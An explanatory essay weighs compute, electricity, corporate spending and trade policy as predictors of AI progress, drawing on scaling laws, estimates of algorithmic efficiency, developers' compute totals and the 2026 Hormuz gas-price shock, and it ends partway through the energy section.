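# What Best Predicts the Pace of AI Development: Energy, Computing Power, Corporate Spending or Trade Policy?

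## What does it mean to say that one factor best predicts AI progress?

The pace of AI development is the speed at which AI systems gain abilities and come into use. Forecasters mostly look at the chips developers can buy, the electricity that runs them, the money companies spend, and the rules governments set for trade in the hardware. They disagree about which of these inputs best predicts the pace. A common claim is that electricity prices, processing power and corporate interests matter more than trade policy. Trade policy here means tariffs (taxes on imported goods) and export controls, which ban or require a license for the sale of goods such as advanced chips to certain countries.

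The claim that one factor best predicts AI progress combines several ideas. The price of electricity differs from its availability, "corporate interests" can mean spending or lobbying, and "progress" has at least four meanings, so the best predictor can depend on which meaning is used.

### From money to capability

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training is the computation that produces a model, including experiments as well as the final run. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Both need computing power, or compute, which analysts count in operations (FLOP) or in numbers of a standard chip. Because chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running collection of findings from a research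 group that tracks the industry, reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100-equivalents.

Power capacity is the most electricity a data center can draw at once, measured in megawatts or gigawatts. Energy is the electricity it uses over time, which is priced per kilowatt-hour. A one-gigawatt site running at full power for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours. All the data centers in the United Arab Emirates used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). At full power all year, the first gigawatt of the Stargate project near Abu Dhabi would use almost three times as much.

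In the causal chain behind AI progress, money buys chips, and chips in a building with enough power provide compute. Compute combined with methods and data produces capability. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), puts the biggest US technology companies' spending on compute clusters this year at about $670 billion. At a single site, most of the capital goes on chips and other IT equipment, which costs about the same everywhere.

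Governments affect the chain at several points. Export controls determine who may buy chips and chipmaking tools, so they can shift compute between countries even if the world total stays the same. Tariffs raise the price of imports, including goods other than chips. *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, from the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America, counts nearly $580 billion of computing hardware among US imports in 2025 and more than $70 billion of power equipment such as transformers and batteries. A tariff on transformers therefore affects the power supply as well as the budget. Permits and interconnection, which is the study, approval and building work needed to join a data center or power plant to the grid, mostly affect how long projects take. These are policy matters but not trade policy, so evidence that governments matter does not refute the claim.

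### Who holds the claim, and who disputes it

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he expected the cost of energy to be a key indicator of which country wins the AI race, Windows Central reported. His prediction is about countries' relative positions and doesn't address how fast the leaders advance.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also puts electricity first, but for a different reason. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on US computing capacity and ranks price far below "speed-to-power", the time a site waits for electricity. It gives the example of the developer xAI, which rented road-portable gas generators for its Memphis data center because the wait for grid power was so long, even though their unit costs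 were far higher than a large power plant's. CSIS thus supports the claim about electricity but rejects the part about its price.

Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), names compute as the binding constraint on frontier capability. The levers Rostoum lists are energy permits, transmission lines, advanced chip packaging, high-bandwidth memory (the stacked memory attached to AI chips) and export controls. This view is closer to the CSIS position than it seems, because compute requires electricity as well as chips, and Rostoum also thinks electricity increasingly limits what the United States can deploy. Rostoum's view conflicts more sharply with the original claim, which treats computing power and trade policy as alternatives, because Rostoum thinks trade policy helps determine who has computing power.

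Advocates of export controls build on the same point. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), likens compute to oil because both are scarce, valuable, concentrated and controllable. Nvidia has an estimated 80 to 95 percent of the AI chip market, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of leading-edge logic chips, and TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. A government that wants to restrict supply therefore has few companies to deal with. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution objects that scarcity fosters innovation by pushing Chinese companies toward methods that use less compute. IAPS grants that this has happened, but replies that if having less compute were an advantage overall, companies would be selling their chips instead of buying more. This is a convincing argument that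 compute is valuable, but it does not show how much the controls slow anyone down.

CSIS's *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States' $3 Trillion AI Buildout* estimates that current and proposed tariffs could add $75–100 billion to the cost of AI infrastructure over five years. The title refers to Morgan Stanley's projection of a buildout of up to $3 trillion over three years. The added cost is around 3 percent of that total, though the two figures cover different periods.

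"Corporate interests" is the vaguest term in the claim. It could mean willingness to spend, which comes at the start of the causal chain, or influence over government, which overlaps with trade policy. Phenomenal World (2025) recounts that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied the US president to drop a ban on chip exports to China. The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large technology companies, describes a broader pattern in which appeals to national competitiveness shield those companies from regulation. When a company has helped shape an export rule, an analyst could attribute the rule's effect to either corporate interests or trade policy.

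### Four meanings of pace

Pace can mean how fast the best model anywhere improves, released or not. Outsiders cannot track this. METR, which measures what AI agents can do, sometimes tests nonpublic models, but its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns readers not to treat the results as a complete record of the most capable ones.

The best public model is easier to track, and the Epoch Capabilities Index is the broadest measure of it. Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale, using the overlapping results of different models to estimate how hard each benchmark is. This makes it possible to compare models over years in which any single test would go from too hard to too easy. The numbers on the scale are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, set at 150, but equal gaps should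 represent equal gains. Developers can tune their models to do well on particular benchmarks, which can make the index less reliable, as it does the individual tests.

The public frontier has risen by 14 points a year on this scale since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI calculates that it rose by 6 points a year before then. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 on its release on June 9, 2026, and no model had passed it in the data as of September 1. The public frontier therefore stood still for almost three months, but the hidden frontier, set by the models developers were running internally, may have kept advancing.

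METR's time horizon, the other common measure, is the length of task that a model can complete at a set success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is the time a human expert takes. METR runs each agent on more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours 17 minutes, though the agent itself usually finishes such tasks much faster. Forecasters like the measure because hours of human work are easy to interpret, and a panel predicts it in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. METR (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

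The two measures roughly agree. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon, so 14 points a year implies a doubling every 130 days. They agree this closely partly by chance, because the two trends start at different dates. The time horizon is also becoming less reliable for the best models. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks, and it had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks.

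Pace can also mean how far one country lags behind the leader. A trade rule could lengthen that lag without slowing the frontier. Chinese models have trailed US ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. The US frontier had passed that level with GPT-5.4 Pro in early March, a little over four months earlier, though each score is uncertain by two or three points.

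How widely people use AI is also a separate matter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 700 million people were using leading systems every week by early 2026. In some countries more than half the population used AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share was probably below 10 percent. Use depends on the price and supply of inference, which can improve while the best model stays the same. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

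### Binding constraints

Suppose a country owns chips that would draw 10 gigawatts at full load, but its data centers have only 7 gigawatts of power capacity. It can run 7 gigawatts' worth of chips. If it buys another 2 gigawatts' worth, it still runs 7. If it adds 1 gigawatt of power instead, it runs 8. Working compute follows the smaller of the two quantities:

working compute = min(chips, power) = min(10, 7) = 7

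Power is then the binding constraint, meaning it is the input in shortest supply and more of the others would not raise output. Once power capacity passes 10 gigawatts, chips become the constraint instead, and a forecast based on power starts to fail.

CSIS wrote in 2025 that hyperscalers, the few largest operators of cloud data centers, lacked the electricity to run the chips they already had. Phillips-Robins and colleagues are more cautious. They note that chips usually arrive at the end of construction, but say that chips could sit in warehouses if delivery schedules become fixed in advance. The constraint can also differ by place. A new site in Northern Virginia may wait up to seven years for power, while Chinese developers are short of advanced chips. The constraint can differ even within one country's power system. Gillett (2026), in *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*, argues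 that the United States has enough electricity but struggles to get it where data centers need it.

The arithmetic above assumes that one input cannot replace another. That assumption is safe for chips and power, but much less safe for researchers and compute. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in the example; when σ is well above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates σ for research compute and human research effort at AI developers. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, but in an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, σ is close to zero. Whether compute limits AI research therefore depends on which model is right,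 which cannot yet be determined from the available data.

### Prediction and causation

A factor predicts AI progress if knowing it improves a forecast, but it causes progress only if changing it would change the result. For example, corporate orders for chips and buildings are a good guide to next year's compute, but companies place them because they expect better models, and revenue from better models pays for the next round of orders. Some of the correlation between spending and progress therefore exists because progress increases spending.

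Inputs that rise together cause another difficulty. Staff at frontier developers grew roughly two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to estimates in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), and compute grew quickly over the same years. Suppose, for illustration, that compute triples and staff doubles every year, while capability grows at a steady rate g. Then every pair of weights a and b that satisfies

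a · ln 3 + b · ln 2 = g

fits the record equally well. One analyst can credit nearly everything to compute and another nearly everything to people, and no amount of further data from the same steady trend will decide between them. Only a period in which the two inputs part company would help.

Models rely on assumptions where evidence is missing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. If human labor also contributes and keeps growing at its old rate, time horizon growth falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. Both figures follow from the structure of the model, since compute growth has not yet halved in a way that would test them.

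A trend over time can also partly reflect growth in compute. Researchers usually chart algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods that lowers the compute needed for a given capability, as a trend over the years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Together they account for 88 percent of the paper's extrapolated gains, measured in logarithms. If that is right, some of the progress usually credited to new ideas came from growth in compute.

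A factor can also be indispensable and still predict almost nothing. Leading AI chips require ASML's machines, but as long as ASML delivers them every year, knowing this doesn't help predict which years will bring faster progress. A factor's predictive value depends on the size of its effect multiplied by how much it varies. Access to chipmaking tools varies far more between countries than from year to year because of export controls, so it may explain a good deal about China's lag but very little about the pace of progress at the frontier.

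Phillips-Robins and colleagues come closest to directly comparing these factors. They modeled a 100-megawatt US data center worth roughly $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay would cost it $543 million, a doubling of electricity prices $441 million, and moderate tariffs on servers $172 million. That order ranks power above tariffs, but it depends on the size of the changes compared. A 25 percent rise in electricity prices would cost $110 million, less than the tariffs, and a three-month delay would cost $178 million, about the same as them. The dollar figures also don't translate directly into months of AI progress, because they measure the site's value to its owner and a 100-megawatt site is now too small for frontier training.

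## How closely do AI capabilities follow computing power?

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's training compute to its error. Developers measure the error as loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The best-known scaling law comes from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla. It gives the loss L of a model with N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) after training on D tokens (words or parts of words):

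L = 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28 + 1.69

The first two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. The 1.69 remains at any size, because nothing can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more data. For the best choice, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* works out how the avoidable part of the loss depends on compute C alone:

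L − 1.69 = (5.4 × 10¹⁹ / C)^(1/6.5)

The avoidable loss is 0.45 at 10²² FLOP and 0.22 at 10²⁴ FLOP. Each halving takes about 90 times more compute, so developers need exponential growth in compute to keep cutting the loss at a steady rate.

Loss does not measure what a model can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead compares models' training compute with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Models trained with ten times more compute tend to score about 15 points higher, which is three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. This relationship is looser than a scaling law because the models differ in many ways besides compute, whereas researchers running a scaling experiment change the compute and keep the method the same.

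### Growth in training compute

Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, gives the same growth rate, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At that rate, compute has doubled every 5.2 months since 2020, growing roughly 10,000-fold in all.

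Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, better chips and longer training runs. Runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. If the number and quality of chips kept growing at the same rates, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5.

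The trend is also least certain in recent years, because little information about training compute has come out since 2024. Epoch AI has listed Grok 4, which xAI released in mid-2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, guesses 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026. If that guess is right, the largest run grew less than threefold in about a year.

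### Estimating progress in methods

Analysts usually estimate algorithmic progress as the part of capability growth that compute does not explain. Economists measure productivity similarly, as the output growth that labor and capital do not explain. If a new model matches last year's with a third of the training compute, methods have become three times as efficient. Analysts then multiply efficiency by training compute to get "effective compute". *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts growth in effective compute at about tenfold a year, counting better chips, higher spending and better algorithms.

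One way to estimate efficiency is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it over time, and measure how quickly the compute they needed fell. The other is to fit a statistical model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries both, and its simplest regression is

capability = k × ln(compute) + b × (years since the first model)

Here b is the yearly gain at constant compute. Dividing b by k gives the increase in compute that would have produced the same gain, which is about 20-fold a year.

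*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) reports estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3 to 60 times a year. The low estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. The high one comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by MIRI, a research institute that favors international limits on AI. Ho's more recent guess, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold a year.

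The choice of efficiency estimate greatly affects how much AI progress is attributed to computing power. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows by a factor of g, compute accounts for ln 5 / (ln 5 + ln g) of the growth in effective compute. The last column of the table applies this formula to each estimate.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty | Compute's share |
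|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 59% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× | 47% |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 41% |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, regression | 20× | 7× to 40× | 35% |
| MIRI | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200×, around a best guess of 20× | 28% to 37% |

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measure different things. The 2024 study covers 2012 to 2023 and only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. MIRI's study covers 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, which shapes the model for particular uses. It also measures how little compute later models need to match a level of capability that has already been reached. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B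 and Grok 3, which used so much compute to make up for inefficient methods that almost any successor would look efficient beside them.

A developer can also catch up with little compute by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation looks like a huge gain in efficiency. It does much less to advance the frontier, since it needs a better model to copy.

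The data are also thin. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold efficiency gain in a month, which compounds to 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, a year. Researchers avoid such absurd results by building assumptions into their statistical models, but the assumptions can be wrong. The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR, showed that the estimate is biased if developers with better methods tend to use more or less compute than others. Ho accepts that true progress could be as much as nine times slower than his study found.

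*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites three sources that put algorithmic progress at about three- or fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one is the 2024 study, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third is an estimate based on the falling price of AI. Progress of several times a year seems likely, but the evidence does not support a more precise figure.

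### Methods that pay off at scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first released in November 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to explain the 2024 study's total gain in efficiency, which was 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They trained small models with old and new methods instead of inferring progress from finished models.

The researchers began by changing one component of a small transformer at a time, such as its optimizer or the way it represents word order, and measuring how much compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold advantage over the older LSTM design, rather than the 21.7-fold advantage predicted by multiplying the separate results. The researchers then added published estimates for three improvements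 they had not tested: better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. These brought the total gain to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

The second set of experiments tested whether some gains grow with compute. The team trained modern transformers, "retro" transformers without four later improvements, and LSTMs, all at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters. In each family the avoidable loss fell as a power of compute:

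- modern transformer: C^−0.093
- retro transformer: C^−0.089
- LSTM: C^−0.067

The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the later improvements help about equally at every size. The LSTM's exponent is closer to zero, so it falls further behind as compute grows. Halving the avoidable loss would take about 1,700 times more compute for the modern transformer and about 31,000 times more for the LSTM. Both numbers are far above Chinchilla's 90, but that figure came from different data and a different way of splitting text, and the constants in a scaling law hold only for the setup that produced them.

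The other gain that depends on scale comes from changing how developers divide compute between model size and data. A 2020 rule put most of any extra compute into larger models, while the Chinchilla rule divides it almost evenly. Gundlach's team used the rules' formulas to calculate the benefit of switching, assuming that developers had followed each rule, and did not test it by experiment.

At a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the team's extrapolation gives an efficiency gain of 352-fold from the transformer, 3.7-fold from the new division of compute and 2.6-fold from everything else. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, and the first two account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) converts the remaining 2.6-fold into a rate of 0.09 a year, or about 9 percent, which is far below the usual estimates.

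These totals rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of the compute in that 2023 budget. When the researchers varied the gap between the transformer and LSTM exponents by 25 percent, keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, though the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain. Epoch AI adds that the study included no experiments on data and left out post-training. It also notes that capabilities kept improving in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than methods that need scale. The evidence that some methods gain value with scale is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the 88 percent figure.

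If better methods help mainly at large scale, a shortage of compute limits both the size of models and the benefit of new methods. Small developers gain much less than large ones. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold the study attributes to better hardware. Researchers may also overlook a good idea because it does little in a small test. Even DeepSeek, the Chinese developer known for training a strong model with relatively few chips, relied most on innovations that work best at scale, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*.

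The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. When Gundlach's team compared a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers with LSTMs, they measured an efficiency gain of about 63 percent a year. Compared with ordinary transformers, the same models had a constant twofold advantage. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress, nevertheless treats these results as only weak evidence that past rates are a bad guide to future ones. It treats them as somewhat stronger evidence that restricting research on algorithms would fail unless governments also restricted compute.

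### A problem with the usual formula

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, concludes that Gundlach's results invalidate the standard formula. That formula makes capability C the product of algorithms A and training compute T:

C = A × T

As an extreme alternative, the paper offers

C = min(A, T) × T

Under this version, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. Suppose algorithms (A) stay at 100 while compute (T) rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 10 × 10 = 100 to 100 × 100 = 10,000. An analyst using the usual formula would divide capability by compute, get 10 for the first date and 100 for the second, and report a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though the algorithms had not changed. If compute then stayed at 100, better algorithms would not increase capability.

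The same paper suggests a more hopeful explanation. Developers may have found methods suited to large scale because they were scaling up and had little reason to look for others. In a lasting compute shortage, they might find methods that make better use of small training runs, as university labs already do to some extent. A shortage would then redirect algorithmic progress instead of stopping it. The historical record cannot show which explanation is right, because frontier compute has grown throughout.

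### Compute for experiments

The fivefold trend describes individual training runs, but most research compute is used for other work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models, are similar.

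Developers run experiments to test whether a training recipe works before they commit to an expensive run. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, gives Grok 4 as a possible example of what happens without enough experiments. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked the other developers' improvements in method.

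A developer's total compute may therefore be a better guide to its progress than the size of its largest run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total rose about 17-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Research's share of the total fell to about half in 2025, with the rest going to inference for customers.

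The contributions of compute and methods are also hard to separate. When a developer finds a better method by using more chips to test more ideas, the standard calculation attributes the gain to algorithms, although compute helped produce it.

### Data, researchers and AI doing research

Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Chinchilla's formula includes the amount of data but not its quality, which may matter more. Ho points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold progress a year would make the newer model about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't differ nearly enough to explain a gain that large. According to Epoch AI, much of the difference could come from data, because developers now filter web text heavily, generate training examples with other models and spend billions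 of dollars on specialized material.

Researchers' pay is also a major cost, making up around a third of the cost of training models by one estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. AI systems now do some of the researchers' work, though their contribution is hard to measure. In a METR survey, technical workers thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and Anthropic's staff put their own gain at about fourfold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

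The paper also calculates that for progress to accelerate without any growth in chips or staff, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would need to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's fourfold gain, probably an overestimate, came over a rise of 16 points, or 9 percent per point. By this rough calculation, AI is speeding up research but cannot yet sustain an acceleration by itself. The benefit per point is probably rising.

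Two experiments show the limits of AI agents as researchers and how they are improving. METR (2026) had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. A 1 percent improvement costs about $2,500 in human labor. Agents found the easy improvements cheaply, but people were better value above a budget somewhere between $0 and $3,000. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems' research judgment with that of human experts. After 30 hours of work on a graphics processor, only 21 percent of runs with GPT-5 could still improve their chosen solution, compared with 43 percent of runs with the newer Claude Fable 5.1.

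As AI agents take over more of the research, computing power improves AI capabilities in another way, by running those agents, and less of the progress depends only on people.

### A shared trend over time

Any two things that grow steadily will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* shows that OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons both rose exponentially from 2018 to 2025. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a model's release date alone accounts for about half the variation in the main factor behind its benchmark scores, and that adding compute to release date explains no more of the overlap between benchmarks. This gives some support to the objection that compute and capabilities may correlate only because both have grown over time, but the study was designed to explain why benchmarks rise together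 and did not directly test the effect of compute.

Scaling experiments address part of the objection. When Gundlach's team trained a range of transformers with the same method and data, loss closely followed a downward curve as compute rose, and the passage of time played no part. This is good evidence that more compute causes lower loss, but it covers only loss, and only in very small models.

The best evidence for full-sized models is *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which analyzes 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. Its regressions estimate the effects of release date and developer separately, so general improvement over time is not counted as an effect of compute. At the frontier, higher training compute still explains 80 to 90 percent of differences in performance. But the study covers only non-reasoning models, and the relationship changed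 when developers introduced reasoning models.

In September 2024, the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index sped up from 6 points a year to 14, while the long-run growth in training compute stayed at fivefold a year. The relationship between compute and index scores described earlier implies that fivefold growth adds about 10 points a year, which is more than the index was gaining before the change and less than it gained afterward. A forecaster who followed training compute would have correctly predicted that models would keep improving but would have missed the change of pace. The new method behind the faster rise also devoted more compute to reasoning when models are used.

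### Developers compared at one date

Comparing developers at a single date removes the time trend altogether. Epoch AI estimates their total compute at the end of 2025 as follows.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
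| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Developers do not rank in the same order by compute as by model capability. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, yet its Claude Fable 5 took the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index in June 2026 and still held it in September. Differences in method clearly matter among the leaders. "Secret Sauce" attributes 14 to 18 percent of performance differences across its whole sample to the developer, and OpenAI's GPT-5 beat its earlier GPT-4.5 on many benchmarks, probably with less training compute.

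This is a weak test, though, because the leaders have similar amounts of compute. If total compute affected scores the way training compute does, OpenAI's advantage over Anthropic would add about 2.5 points, which is within the error of a single score. Even its nearly threefold advantage over SpaceXAI would add only about 7 points, or six months of progress at the recent rate. All five developers also have far more compute than most companies and universities that train models. Compute explains who can compete at the frontier much better than it explains which of the leaders is ahead in a given month.

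## Does the price of electricity matter?

Making chips, training models and running them all take electricity, so a higher electricity price raises the cost of all three. How much that slows AI depends on electricity's share of each cost. In 2026 a war in the Persian Gulf more than doubled the price of natural gas in Europe and East Asia, which tested how well the industry copes with an energy shock.

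### Electricity's share of the cost

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours (one H100-hour is one chip running for an hour). An H100 draws at most 0.7 kilowatts. Other hardware, such as network switches, multiplies that by 2.03, and cooling and power conversion multiply it by another 1.2. The average draw during training is about three-quarters of the peak.

246 million × 0.7 × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 315 million kWh

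Epoch AI estimates that the run used 310 million kWh of electricity and cost $490 million. At 7 cents per kWh, the electricity would cost $21.7 million, or about 4 percent of the total. xAI probably paid more than 7 cents per kWh for power from its mobile gas generators. Epoch AI assumed a price between 8 and 20 cents, which would make electricity 5 to 13 percent of the total.

Energy made up a similar share of the cost of earlier models. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that energy averaged 9 percent of the hardware and energy cost of final training runs up to 2023. When they included experiments and research staff pay for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, energy was 2 to 6 percent of the total. They counted only the value that hardware lost while in use, so although GPT-4's hardware cost about $800 million to buy, the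 hardware and energy for its final run came to only $40 million.

Electricity is also a small part of the cost of running chips. At US prices, an H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and rents for more than $15,000, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026). Electricity would have to become many times more expensive before a company that already owns the chip would save money by switching it off.

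Chip factories use a great deal of power, but it costs little relative to their revenue. TSMC used 25,000 gigawatt-hours in 2024, about 8 percent of Taiwan's electricity. At the average industrial price, that would have cost about $3 billion, or roughly 3 percent of the company's revenue.

| Stage | Electricity cost | Compared with | Share | If the price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Grok 4, at 7 cents per kWh | $22 million | $490 million total cost | 4% | The total rises to $512 million |
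| Running an H100 for a year | $1,000 | $15,000 rental income | 7% | Income after electricity falls from $14,000 to $13,000 |
| Making chips at TSMC, 2024 | $3 billion | Annual revenue | 3% | The operating margin, above 50%, falls by 3 points |

The effect on the price of a finished chip is even smaller. In Epoch AI's example, Nvidia sells a chip for $40,000 and pays its suppliers $10,000. If all $10,000 went to TSMC, it would spend about $300 of that on electricity, so doubling the price of power would add less than 1 percent to the price of the chip.

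If the price of electricity doubled from 7 to 14 cents per kilowatt-hour, a developer with a fixed budget could afford about 4 percent less training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, so about ten days of growth would make up the loss. Even if the price doubled from 20 to 40 cents, making up the loss would take less than a month.

The price of electricity has also varied too little to explain past progress. Adjusted for inflation, the average US price stayed between about 15 and 20 cents per kWh from 2000 to 2024 (Ostrovsky, *What you need to know about AI energy use*, 2026). Training compute for the largest models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020.

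### The closure of the Strait of Hormuz

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf, mostly stopped. The strait had carried about a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas (LNG). Qatar, one of the largest exporters, shipped 18 cargoes in the first six months of the war, compared with 509 in the same months a year earlier, according to Business Today's *LNG traffic through Hormuz returns, but remains 80% below pre war levels* (2026).

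*Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran* (Saul, Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that a ceasefire in April did not reopen the Strait of Hormuz, and that Iran resumed its attacks on ships after another in June broke down. In October, 31 loaded LNG tankers left through the strait, the most since February, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Hormuz LNG traffic hits highest in October since Iran war began*. About 86 do so in a normal month. Mediafax's *Atacuri asupra petrolierelor și mine navale în Strâmtoarea Ormuz* reported that attacks on tankers continued in early December while Qatar, Oman and Pakistan tried to revive negotiations.

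By early April gas prices had risen about 70 percent in Europe and Asia, and they then rose much further. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the monthly average price per million British thermal units rose from $11.27 in February to $28.51 in October for the European benchmark, and from $10.82 to $28.59 for the East Asian one.

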